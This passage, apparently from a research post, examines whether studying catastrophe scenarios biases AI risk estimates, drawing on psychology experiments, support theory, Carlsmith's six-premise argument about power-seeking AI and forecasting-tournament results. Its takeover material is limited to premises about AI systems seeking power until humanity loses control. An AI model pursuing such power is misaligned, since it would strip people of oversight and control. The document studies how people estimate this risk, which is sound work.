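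The negative encounters started well below the neutral ones and ended level with them. When half of the students estimated how much of their next five years would be negative, they said 18%, against 44% for neutral. So they considered unpleasant encounters less likely, and repetition made them overlook that. Their estimates count against the explanation that repetition corrected a reluctance to believe in unpleasant things.

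The rise for negative encounters was about 0.7 of the standard deviation between students. In the imaginary population with a median p(doom) of 1.8%, an equal shift would add about one unit of log-odds and raise the median to about 5%. Selection with a bar of 5% raised it to 9.6%, so an effect like this could matter without accounting for most of the gap. The comparison is very loose, because rating how plausible it is to have a row with a friend at a baseball ground is very different from estimating the probability of extinction.

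The experiment compared only two amounts of repetition, a day apart, so it is also unclear what happens after five repetitions or five hundred. The effect might keep growing, or it might stop once the imagined event feels as ordinary as a neutral one.

Repeatedly imagining an event can also make it seem less plausible. *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) found this effect when people repeatedly imagined ways in which past events in their own lives could have turned out differently. A researcher who keeps going over how a real AI incident might have ended in disaster is doing something closer to this than to imagining the future. The contrast doesn't support strong conclusions, but it is evidence against any simple rule that rehearsal makes events seem more likely.

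### Fear and anger

Thinking about catastrophe for a living can also be frightening, and fear alone might raise risk estimates. In 1983, Johnson and Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style account of someone's death. Afterwards, the readers gave higher estimates of how often people die from many causes. Estimates rose about as much for unrelated risks as for causes like the one in the story, although the psychologists had expected a larger increase for similar causes. A story about a happy event lowered estimates across the board.

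Similarly, during the swine flu outbreak of 2009, people who had just walked past someone sneezing thought they were at greater risk of serious disease than people who had not. That was perhaps reasonable, but they also thought they were at greater risk of having a heart attack and of dying from a crime or an accident, although a sneeze is almost no evidence of those risks.

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues ran an experiment on 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, chosen to represent the country. They used news reports and short writing tasks to make some participants more afraid and others angrier. They reported in 2003 that fear raised people's estimates of risk, both from terrorism and from more ordinary causes, while anger lowered them. People who were more fearful to begin with also gave higher estimates, but that is weaker evidence that fear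 raises estimates, since believing that you are in danger is a good reason to be afraid.

In a 2001 review of emotion and risk, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the fear someone feels while thinking about a danger from the regret or distress they expect to feel if it happens. A researcher can expect an AI catastrophe to be horrifying and still feel calm at work. The experiments above concern the first kind of emotion. If years of threat modelling make the subject routine, that fear may fade, along with its effect on estimates.

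Some safety researchers are furious with AI companies, and Lerner's result would predict lower risk estimates from them than from colleagues who are merely scared. That seems doubtful when the anger is about recklessness with a dangerous technology. But the experiment found the same pattern with anger about terrorism, so the prediction can't be dismissed for that reason alone.

The effect of fear is easier to test than the effect of imagination, because fear should produce a distinctive pattern in people's estimates. If general fearfulness drives the estimates, people who give high figures for AI should also give high figures for dangers that have little to do with AI. Researchers can check for this pattern in forecasting tournaments. Finding it wouldn't prove that AI safety work made people fearful, since fearful people may be drawn to the work.

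### Reading about AI catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online surveys with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. They mainly wanted to find out whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent sign that it does.

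The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone could raise their answer because they now thought AI was more powerful, without thinking a disaster was any more likely. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question mixed different things, and in later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years. They report how the catastrophe headlines affected the capability ratings, but give no corresponding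 estimate for the likelihood of catastrophe.

The results offer weak evidence of the spillover that Johnson and Tversky found. In the first study, headlines about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18. In the third study, the rise was 0.12 and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Even a clear increase in the judged likelihood of catastrophe would not have shown distortion. A headline reporting that respected scientists fear extinction gives readers relevant information, and it may be sensible for them to worry more. Because the control group saw no headlines, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of this information from the effect of its alarming presentation.

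In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see what moves people to act. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health work better. The experiment doesn't measure p(doom), because caring about an issue is different from thinking it probable. But avoiding thoughts of death is a plausible reason why members of the public can read a terrifying scenario and barely raise their estimates.

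### From students to professionals

The experiments make it plausible that imagining or explaining a catastrophe for a few minutes will raise a layperson's estimate of how likely it is. They are much weaker evidence about someone who has done this for six years. Apart from a randomised reading test on AI experts, nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on people who study disasters professionally, or to have had anyone imagine a disaster repeatedly for months. Of the follow-ups mentioned above, one lasted a week and the other two to three months, and the longer one was about cable television rather than a catastrophe.

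The closest thing to evidence on professionals comes from clinical psychology. Clinicians used to believe that suspicious patients draw eyes in a peculiar way when asked to draw a person. Chapman and Chapman gave untrained people drawings paired with descriptions of patients, and the participants reported many of the same links that clinicians believed in, whether or not the links were in the material. Tversky and Kahneman recount that the illusion persisted even when the true relationship was the opposite. People saw the link because suspicion makes them think of eyes. Years of seeing real patients had apparently not corrected a mistake that untrained people also make. Researchers working on human extinction lack even the feedback clinicians get from seeing how patients turn out, which makes a persistent error among them more plausible.

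However, there are good reasons to expect smaller effects in researchers. Ten minutes of imagining could sway a student in 1976 who had barely thought about the election. A researcher who has been through the arguments for and against AI catastrophe many times has a more settled opinion, which one more scenario will change little. If there is a distortion, most of it may have happened in the first few months on the job, in which case comparing researchers with five and ten years' experience would not detect it.

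AI safety researchers have also known about availability for a long time. *Availability*, an essay in the Sequences, which were formative reading for many people in the field, explains it with a study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Knowing about a bias may help if it leads people to change how they work, for instance by writing out plausible good outcomes too. Wanting to be accurate may not help much by itself. When Tversky and Kahneman paid participants for accurate answers about the letters, the participants made the same mistakes.

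Clinical research on anxiety covers people who have dwelt on bad outcomes for years. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* notes that patients with anxiety disorders imagine bad futures more vivid​ly and think them more likely, and that people who engage in more repetitive negative thinking are more likely to develop symptoms. But these patients' thoughts are mostly about their own lives and are involuntary, whereas a researcher writes a scenario deliberately, shows it to colleagues who may criticize it harshly, and can stop thinking about it after work.

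## Experiments on building detailed scenarios

A threat model has a structure that an anxious thought usually lacks, because its writer divides a disaster into routes, steps and details. The way the writer divides it can make the disaster seem more or less probable, even if the writer learns nothing new about AI.

### How detail makes a story convincing

Two events can't be more likely to occur together than either one is to occur. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction rule and showed that people readily break it. They described a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, who had cared about discrimination as a student and gone on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist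 bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer. Linda sounds like a feminist, and the students seem to have judged how well each answer matched her description instead of how probable it was.

Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. When practising doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they put an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases. Training in statistics helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda when asked for ratings. Some psychologists think people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and the error is much rarer when people are asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description.

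The results on forecasts are closer to threat modelling. In 1982, some students estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the following year. Others estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric means of their answers, which suit small probabilities, were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

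Tversky and Kahneman then tried this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Similarly, the forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

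No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Some who saw the shorter version may not have thought of Poland, which the longer version mentioned. In that case the longer version improved forecasters' thinking, and the mistake was in the low estimates for the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is if its cause occurs, and that the high answer raises their estimate of both occurring. A reminder should matter little to a safety researcher who already knows the possible causes, but a strong link between a cause and its effect could still raise their estimate of both occurring.

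Stories about AI contain many such links. In the "AI 2027" ending with the bioweapons and drones, each event follows naturally from the one before, which makes the story easier to believe. But the probability of that exact sequence must be far lower than the probability that AI kills everyone in some way. Safety researchers have been warned about this. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, retells the diplomatic experiment and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

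By the same rule, a critic who shows that the drones are implausible makes an already very improbable story less probable, but gives little reason to lower the estimate of the general risk. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to assess its probability.

### Listing the ways a disaster could happen

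Adding steps to a story makes it less probable, but adding other ways a disaster could happen should leave the disaster's total probability unchanged if the forecaster had already allowed for them. People often fail to allow for them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how a complicated system could fail. This one had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a branch for all other problems.

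Some participants saw the whole tree, and others saw one with three branches missing. All of them estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" needed on the shorter tree | "Other" given on the shorter tree |
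|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students who saw the same shorter tree made only 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still didn't adjust fully.

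In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. Outsiders might plausibly underestimate the risk from AI in the same way. Someone who knows only the story of a robot uprising, and finds it silly, is looking at a tree with one branch. Specialists know about more routes to catastrophe, which could explain some of the gap between their estimates and other people's.

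But the experiments also give reason to distrust specialists' lists. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches, even though these covered the same faults. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects. Dividing one kind of AI takeover into five named kinds may therefore influence readers more than describing it at great length.

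### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are two descriptions and exactly one of them must be true, the judged probability of A is

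P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. So far this is ordinary arithmetic. The theory's distinctive claim is about what happens when someone unpacks a description, which means replacing it with a list of the ways it could come true. If A₁ and A₂ are the only two ways in which A could happen, and can't both happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

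People tend to judge an event more probable when the ways it could happen are listed, and the total tends to be higher still when they judge each way separately. This is called the unpacking effect. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) suggests two reasons for it. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may draw more attention to possibilities they already had in mind. A reminder can correct an estimate that was too low, but extra attention alone is not a reason to raise one.

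To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone is asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. In their mind, "catastrophe" has a support of 10 and "no catastrophe" has 90, so they say 10%. A colleague then asks separately about four routes: an engineered pandemic, an attack on infrastructure, a war that AI sets off, and a takeover by an AI system. Each catastrophe counts only under the route that starts it, so none is counted twice. When the person concentrates on one route, it has a support of 5. The alternative, that this route doesn't happen, has 95, because the three unmentioned routes together add only 5 to the 90 for no catastrophe. The person therefore gives each route 5%. The four answers add up to 20%, twice the estimate for catastrophe as a whole, although the person learned nothing new between the questions.

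The effect also works in reverse. A colleague could unpack "no catastrophe" instead, into futures in which alignment proves easy, governments slow development down, AI progress stalls, or early accidents lead to strict controls. Suppose that listing the possibilities within one question raises support by half:

| How the question describes the two sides | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
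|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side unpacked | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Only catastrophe unpacked | 15 | 90 | 14% |
| Only no catastrophe unpacked | 10 | 135 | 7% |
| Both sides unpacked | 15 | 135 | 10% |

In this example, unpacking both sides returns the estimate to 10% only because it raises the support for both by the same factor. Someone who can think of twenty disasters but only two ways of avoiding them wouldn't get back to 10%.

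Koehler and colleagues found that some evidence increases the excess. They told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but all but seven participants gave a higher total. The totals were larger when the course suited all four majors, like statistics, than when it suited none of them well, like French literature. A statistics course gives a little support to every major, and people raised each estimate without lowering the others enough.

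News that an AI model has become better at planning could work the same way. It makes a pandemic, an infrastructure attack and a takeover all seem more feasible, and a researcher who considers them one at a time may raise each estimate by more than the news warrants. In earlier studies that Koehler and colleagues cite, doctors and options traders also gave probabilities that added up to too much, so professional experience doesn't reliably prevent this.

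Careful forecasters don't always make this mistake, however. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report estimates from a 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with proven records of accurate forecasts. The superforecasters' median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1.8% from pathogens and 0.05% from causes that humans don't create. These add up to just under 8%. The organisers asked separately about such a catastrophe from any cause, and the superforecasters' median was 9.05%. Medians needn't add up exactly, the pathogen figures came from a later survey, and the total can include unlisted dangers. Still, these figures show no sign that dividing the risk into causes inflated it.

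### Dividing one route into stages

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the problem in a different way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith broke it into six premises about the period up to 2070. The systems in question outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

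| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% | 5.4% |
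| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, whether or not it kills everyone. He estimates a 5% chance of such a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The 14% he reaches after four premises is his estimate of the chance that such AI causes serious damage.

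None of the six premises sounds wildly unlikely, but multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. This correct use of the conjunction rule shows how a researcher can spend hundreds of hours on a disaster scenario and still give a lower estimate than many people who haven't. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, tried the same exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Shah got 3%, then reconsidered the fourth premise and thought 4% more reasonable. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both multiplied probabilities for the same six premises.

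Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can also make the result too low. Carlsmith lists the main dangers, and Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "multiple stage fallacy". People dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so the result falls as the number of premises grows. Someone who splits an argument into twenty premises and gives each 95% gets 36%, while splitting the same argument into five premises at 95% each gives 77%.

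People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose two events each have a 30% probability, but the second has an 80% probability if the first happens. The probability of both happening is 24%. A forecaster who neglects the connection will multiply 30% by 30% and get 9%. Similarly, if companies have already deployed AI systems they can't control, other things have probably gone wrong too, and a forecaster judging from today's conditions may not allow for this.

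The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. To reduce the other biases, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises and also in terms of things going well, then adjusted the probabilities until the versions agreed. This was a sensible precaution, but the versions agree because Carlsmith adjusted them, so their agreement isn't evidence that the figure is right.

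In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities can double the overall estimate. If the first five rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be just over 10%, although none would have moved by more than 12 percentage points. A modest bias in the same direction at every stage would have as large an effect, whether it came from optimism, vivid scenarios or friends. Carlsmith had acknowledged the last of these, writing that the people Carlsmith discussed the subject with most were "heavily selected for being concerned".

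Other critics object to the choice of what to divide. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland proposes thinking more about "win states" and argues that it is important to understand which situations would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe. Dividing safety into stages, rather than disaster, can raise the estimated risk. Suppose that safety depends on five things going right, and each has an 80% probability if the earlier ones have gone right. The probability of safety is then 33%, which leaves 67% for disaster. If someone instead divides disaster into five stages and is equally unwilling to go above 80% for any of them, their estimate for disaster can't exceed 33%.

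Both calculations are correct if their premises are true. The disagreement is about whether disaster requires a long series of failures or safety requires a long series of successes, and the rules of probability can't settle that. But a forecaster can do both calculations and check that the probabilities of safety and disaster add up to 100%. If the forecaster gets 33% for safety in one and 33% for disaster in the other, at least one of those estimates is too low.

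### Tetlock's experts

Most of these experiments asked people for a few quick judgments. Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios at greater length, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book about his long study of political forecasting. Advocates of scenario planning hoped that picturing several futures would make experts less attached to the one they expected. Tetlock tested this with exercises on the future of Japan and the future of Canada, including whether Quebec would break away. Participants considered broad possibilities and more specific scenarios for how each could come about.

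The possibilities covered every outcome and excluded one another, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the scenario work, they added up to well over 100%. The experts seem to have found each story believable while thinking about it, and to have raised its probability without lowering the others enough to compensate.

The effect was strongest in experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are comfortable with exceptions. It was weaker in hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory and can easily dismiss a story that conflicts with it. Foxes had forecast better than hedgehogs in the rest of the study. Their willingness to consider other possibilities usually helped them, but in the scenario exercises it led them to take too many possibilities seriously.

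Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar pattern in judgments about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They asked experts how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points in the crisis. The probabilities of peace and violence added up to only slightly more than 100% when the experts judged all the violent endings together, but to well over 100% when they judged six kinds of violent ending separately.

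This experiment is one of the best parallels to p(doom) in the experimental literature. Specialists estimated the probability of a catastrophe that hadn't happened, and their estimates rose when it was divided into several routes. The experiment shows that their answers were inconsistent, but not which were closer to the truth, since nobody knows how near the crisis came to war.

Scaling the estimates afterwards so that they add up to 100% removes little of the increase. The imaginary person gave catastrophe 10% as a whole but a total of 20% when judging four routes separately. If they still give "no catastrophe" 90%, the total is 110%, and scaling everything down in proportion leaves catastrophe at about 18%. To undo the effect, they would have to break down the safe futures as thoroughly as the disasters, or go back to the question as a whole.

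If Tetlock's result carries over to AI, a safety researcher who takes every threat model seriously may be more susceptible than a dogmatic one to distortion from building detailed scenarios. A dogmatic researcher convinced that AI will kill everyone would also resist this effect, but that wouldn't make their estimates more reliable.

### Scenarios as a remedy

Companies and governments mostly use scenarios for another purpose, to stop planners from being too sure of one future. People do tend to be too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that they think has a 98% chance of containing some unknown number, the true value falls outside it 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. Seven internationally known engineers were also overconfident when they predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should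 have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

In 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker tested scenarios as a remedy for overly narrow ranges. Building several scenarios tended to widen the ranges that business students gave for uncertain quantities. That is an improvement for people whose ranges are too narrow, but it doesn't imply that the risk of an AI catastrophe is higher or lower than they thought. After widening their range, someone who gives catastrophe 1% because they expect slow AI progress might raise the figure, and someone who gives 95% because they feel sure of fast progress and failed alignment might lower it.

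Hirt and Markman found that explaining a plausible alternative reduces bias much more than explaining a far-fetched one. For a safety researcher, the best corrective would therefore probably be to write a credible account of how ordinary engineering and regulation could keep AI under control. A sceptic would need to do the opposite and write down the most plausible route to catastrophe they can find.

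Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which experts in freight transport judged long-term infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' opinion of an investment generally improved if it looked useful in the scenario they had considered and worsened if it didn't, so scenario planning didn't simply make them less confident. Experts who worked with several scenarios also came to favour more flexible investments. These were judgments about roads and ports, not about the probability of a disaster, but the participants were specialists doing something close to their normal work.

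The laboratory results support the same conclusion. Listing the specific ways a disaster could happen raises its judged probability, while listing the ways it could be avoided lowers it. Dividing the path to an outcome into many stages also lowers the outcome's judged probability. So scenario work has no built-in tendency to produce a high p(doom), and a safety researcher's habits matter more than the number of hours spent on scenarios. A researcher who collects threat models and considers them one by one will probably come to give higher estimates, while one who multiplies the probabilities of the stages in a single threat model, as Carlsmith did, may well come to give lower ones.

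In AI safety, detailed scenarios probably raise risk estimates more often than they lower them, because researchers seem to write many more detailed disasters than detailed successes. But part of the increase may be justified. Outsiders who have never seen most of the branches are likely to put too little under "all other problems", and we can't determine from the experiments how much of the gap between their estimates and specialists' comes from branches that outsiders have missed and how much from branches that specialists have given too much weight.

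## Tournaments between specialists and generalists

One test would be to show capable outsiders the scenarios they have missed, let them argue with specialists for a few months, and see how far their estimates rise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, did roughly this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run it, describes the aim in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Debates about AI policy depend on forecasts that hardly anyone states, so Karger wanted experts and proven forecasters to write theirs down, even if both groups turned out to be wrong.

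### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar swaps these two figures, which must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. Not all the AI experts were safety researchers, but the experts as a group had been more immersed in catastrophic risks than the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

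Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

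The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. A correct forecast of extinction could not be rewarded afterwards, so they used reciprocal scoring for the more distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly.

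Reciprocal scoring is based on the assumption that people who understand how other informed people think will also be good judges of the question itself. But participants earned points only for their predictions about others, so they could give any figure for extinction by 2100 without losing points.

### The forecasts

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

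| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

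If the gap came from arguments that outsiders hadn't heard, the superforecasters should have moved towards the experts once they heard them. They did not, but this counts only somewhat against that explanation, because the discussions seem to have been rather poor. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. This participant's dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. Another said they had never changed their mind in a comment thread and had kept wishing for a call. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

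The two groups might also have expected powerful AI at different times. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 2%. These figures cover only the people who answered the later survey, and the new question covered extinction from any cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so the apparent rise in their estimate may have come mostly from the wording. If so, much of the disagreement was about what AGI would do after it arrived.

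### The same gap for other dangers

If years of thinking about AI in particular had raised the AI experts' estimates, their gap with the superforecasters should be unusually large. In percentage points it is. The tournament's two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. But percentage points make every gap between small numbers look small. As ratios, the medians for 2100 look different:

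| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that risk | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Any other pathogen kills over 1% | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

Nuclear specialists gave higher estimates of nuclear extinction risk than the superforecasters did, by almost the same factor as AI specialists did for AI extinction risk. The gap may be much larger for extinction caused by advances in biotechnology. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk about 140 times the superforecasters', although that figure depends on how his model spreads the risk over the years.

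The cause of the gap between the two groups is therefore not specific to AI. That weakens explanations based on AI companies' marketing or on the AI safety community's favourite stories. Immersion in catastrophe scenarios could still explain the gap, since nuclear specialists rehearse disasters too. Selection could also explain it, because people who fear nuclear war are probably more likely to study it. The superforecasters may also underestimate the probability of anything unprecedented.

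Comparing groups of experts gives limited evidence about the effect of studying a particular danger. For nuclear extinction by 2050, the median was 0.01% among superforecasters, about 0.07% among specialists in other risks, 0.12% among nuclear specialists and 0.17% among people who study extinction risks in general. Experts on AI or pandemics have no special knowledge of nuclear weapons and haven't spent years on nuclear war scenarios, yet the median for specialists in other risks was nearly four-fifths of the way from the superforecasters' to the nuclear specialists' in log-odds. Studying the particular danger therefore seems to explain at most a small part of the gap.

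The generalists in extinction risk gave the highest figure. This could be because immersion in catastrophe raises estimates across the board, or because the most worried people choose the most general job. There were only 12 nuclear specialists and 15 generalists, so the order of the three expert groups could easily be due to chance. Chance alone is much less likely to explain why all three were so far above the superforecasters.

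### High estimates for everything

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who thought AI riskier also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. We would expect this link between unrelated dangers if general fearfulness were raising their estimates for AI.

Some explanations for the pattern are less troubling. Someone who expects governments to handle emergencies badly has reason to raise their estimate of every kind of disaster. The risks are also connected, since AI could help somebody make a pathogen or start a war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a later panel, some forecasters argued that AI was becoming part of every route to catastrophe.

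Differences in how participants report small probabilities could produce the same correlation. If one participant never reports a probability below 0.1% and another is willing to report 0.0001%, the first will look more fearful about every remote danger, even if the two feel equally safe. Seven participants gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. Ten gave nuclear extinction a probability of zero, including eight superforecasters.

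Some of the people who answered zero were no doubt rounding. Taken literally, though, a zero is a worse mistake than an estimate ten times too high, because its log-odds are minus infinity and no amount of evidence could raise it. If a safety researcher had answered 100%, critics would cite it as proof that the field had lost its judgment.

If immersion seriously distorted researchers' judgment in general, their forecasts on questions with known answers should be somewhat less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. People's estimates of different risks do correlate, but this could reflect fearfulness, a bleak view of institutions, or a habit of rounding to whole percentages.

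### Predicting other people

A result that sceptics often cite is that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of risk. This held among both experts and superforecasters. Hadshar compares the medians of each whole group with those of its best-scoring fifth:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
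|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |

If people who understand others' reasoning also judge AI better, the true risk is probably closer to the lower figures. Some evidence links higher reciprocal scores to greater accuracy on short-range questions. But the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts included only five people, and nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts about 2100.

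The superforecasters' advantage was also narrow. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. That familiarity could help them predict each other's answers without making them better at forecasting events.

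Even within the expert group, the link between low estimates and good scores could arise without any insight. Suppose two AI experts both simply assume that everyone agrees with them, and one puts the chance of extinction at 0.4% while the other puts it at 10%. The first will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, and the second will be far off. The first expert's good score would then come from the low estimate itself, whereas the theory behind the scoring requires good judgment to produce both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does not support the sceptical reading either, since it reports no link between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk.

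### Extreme only at long range

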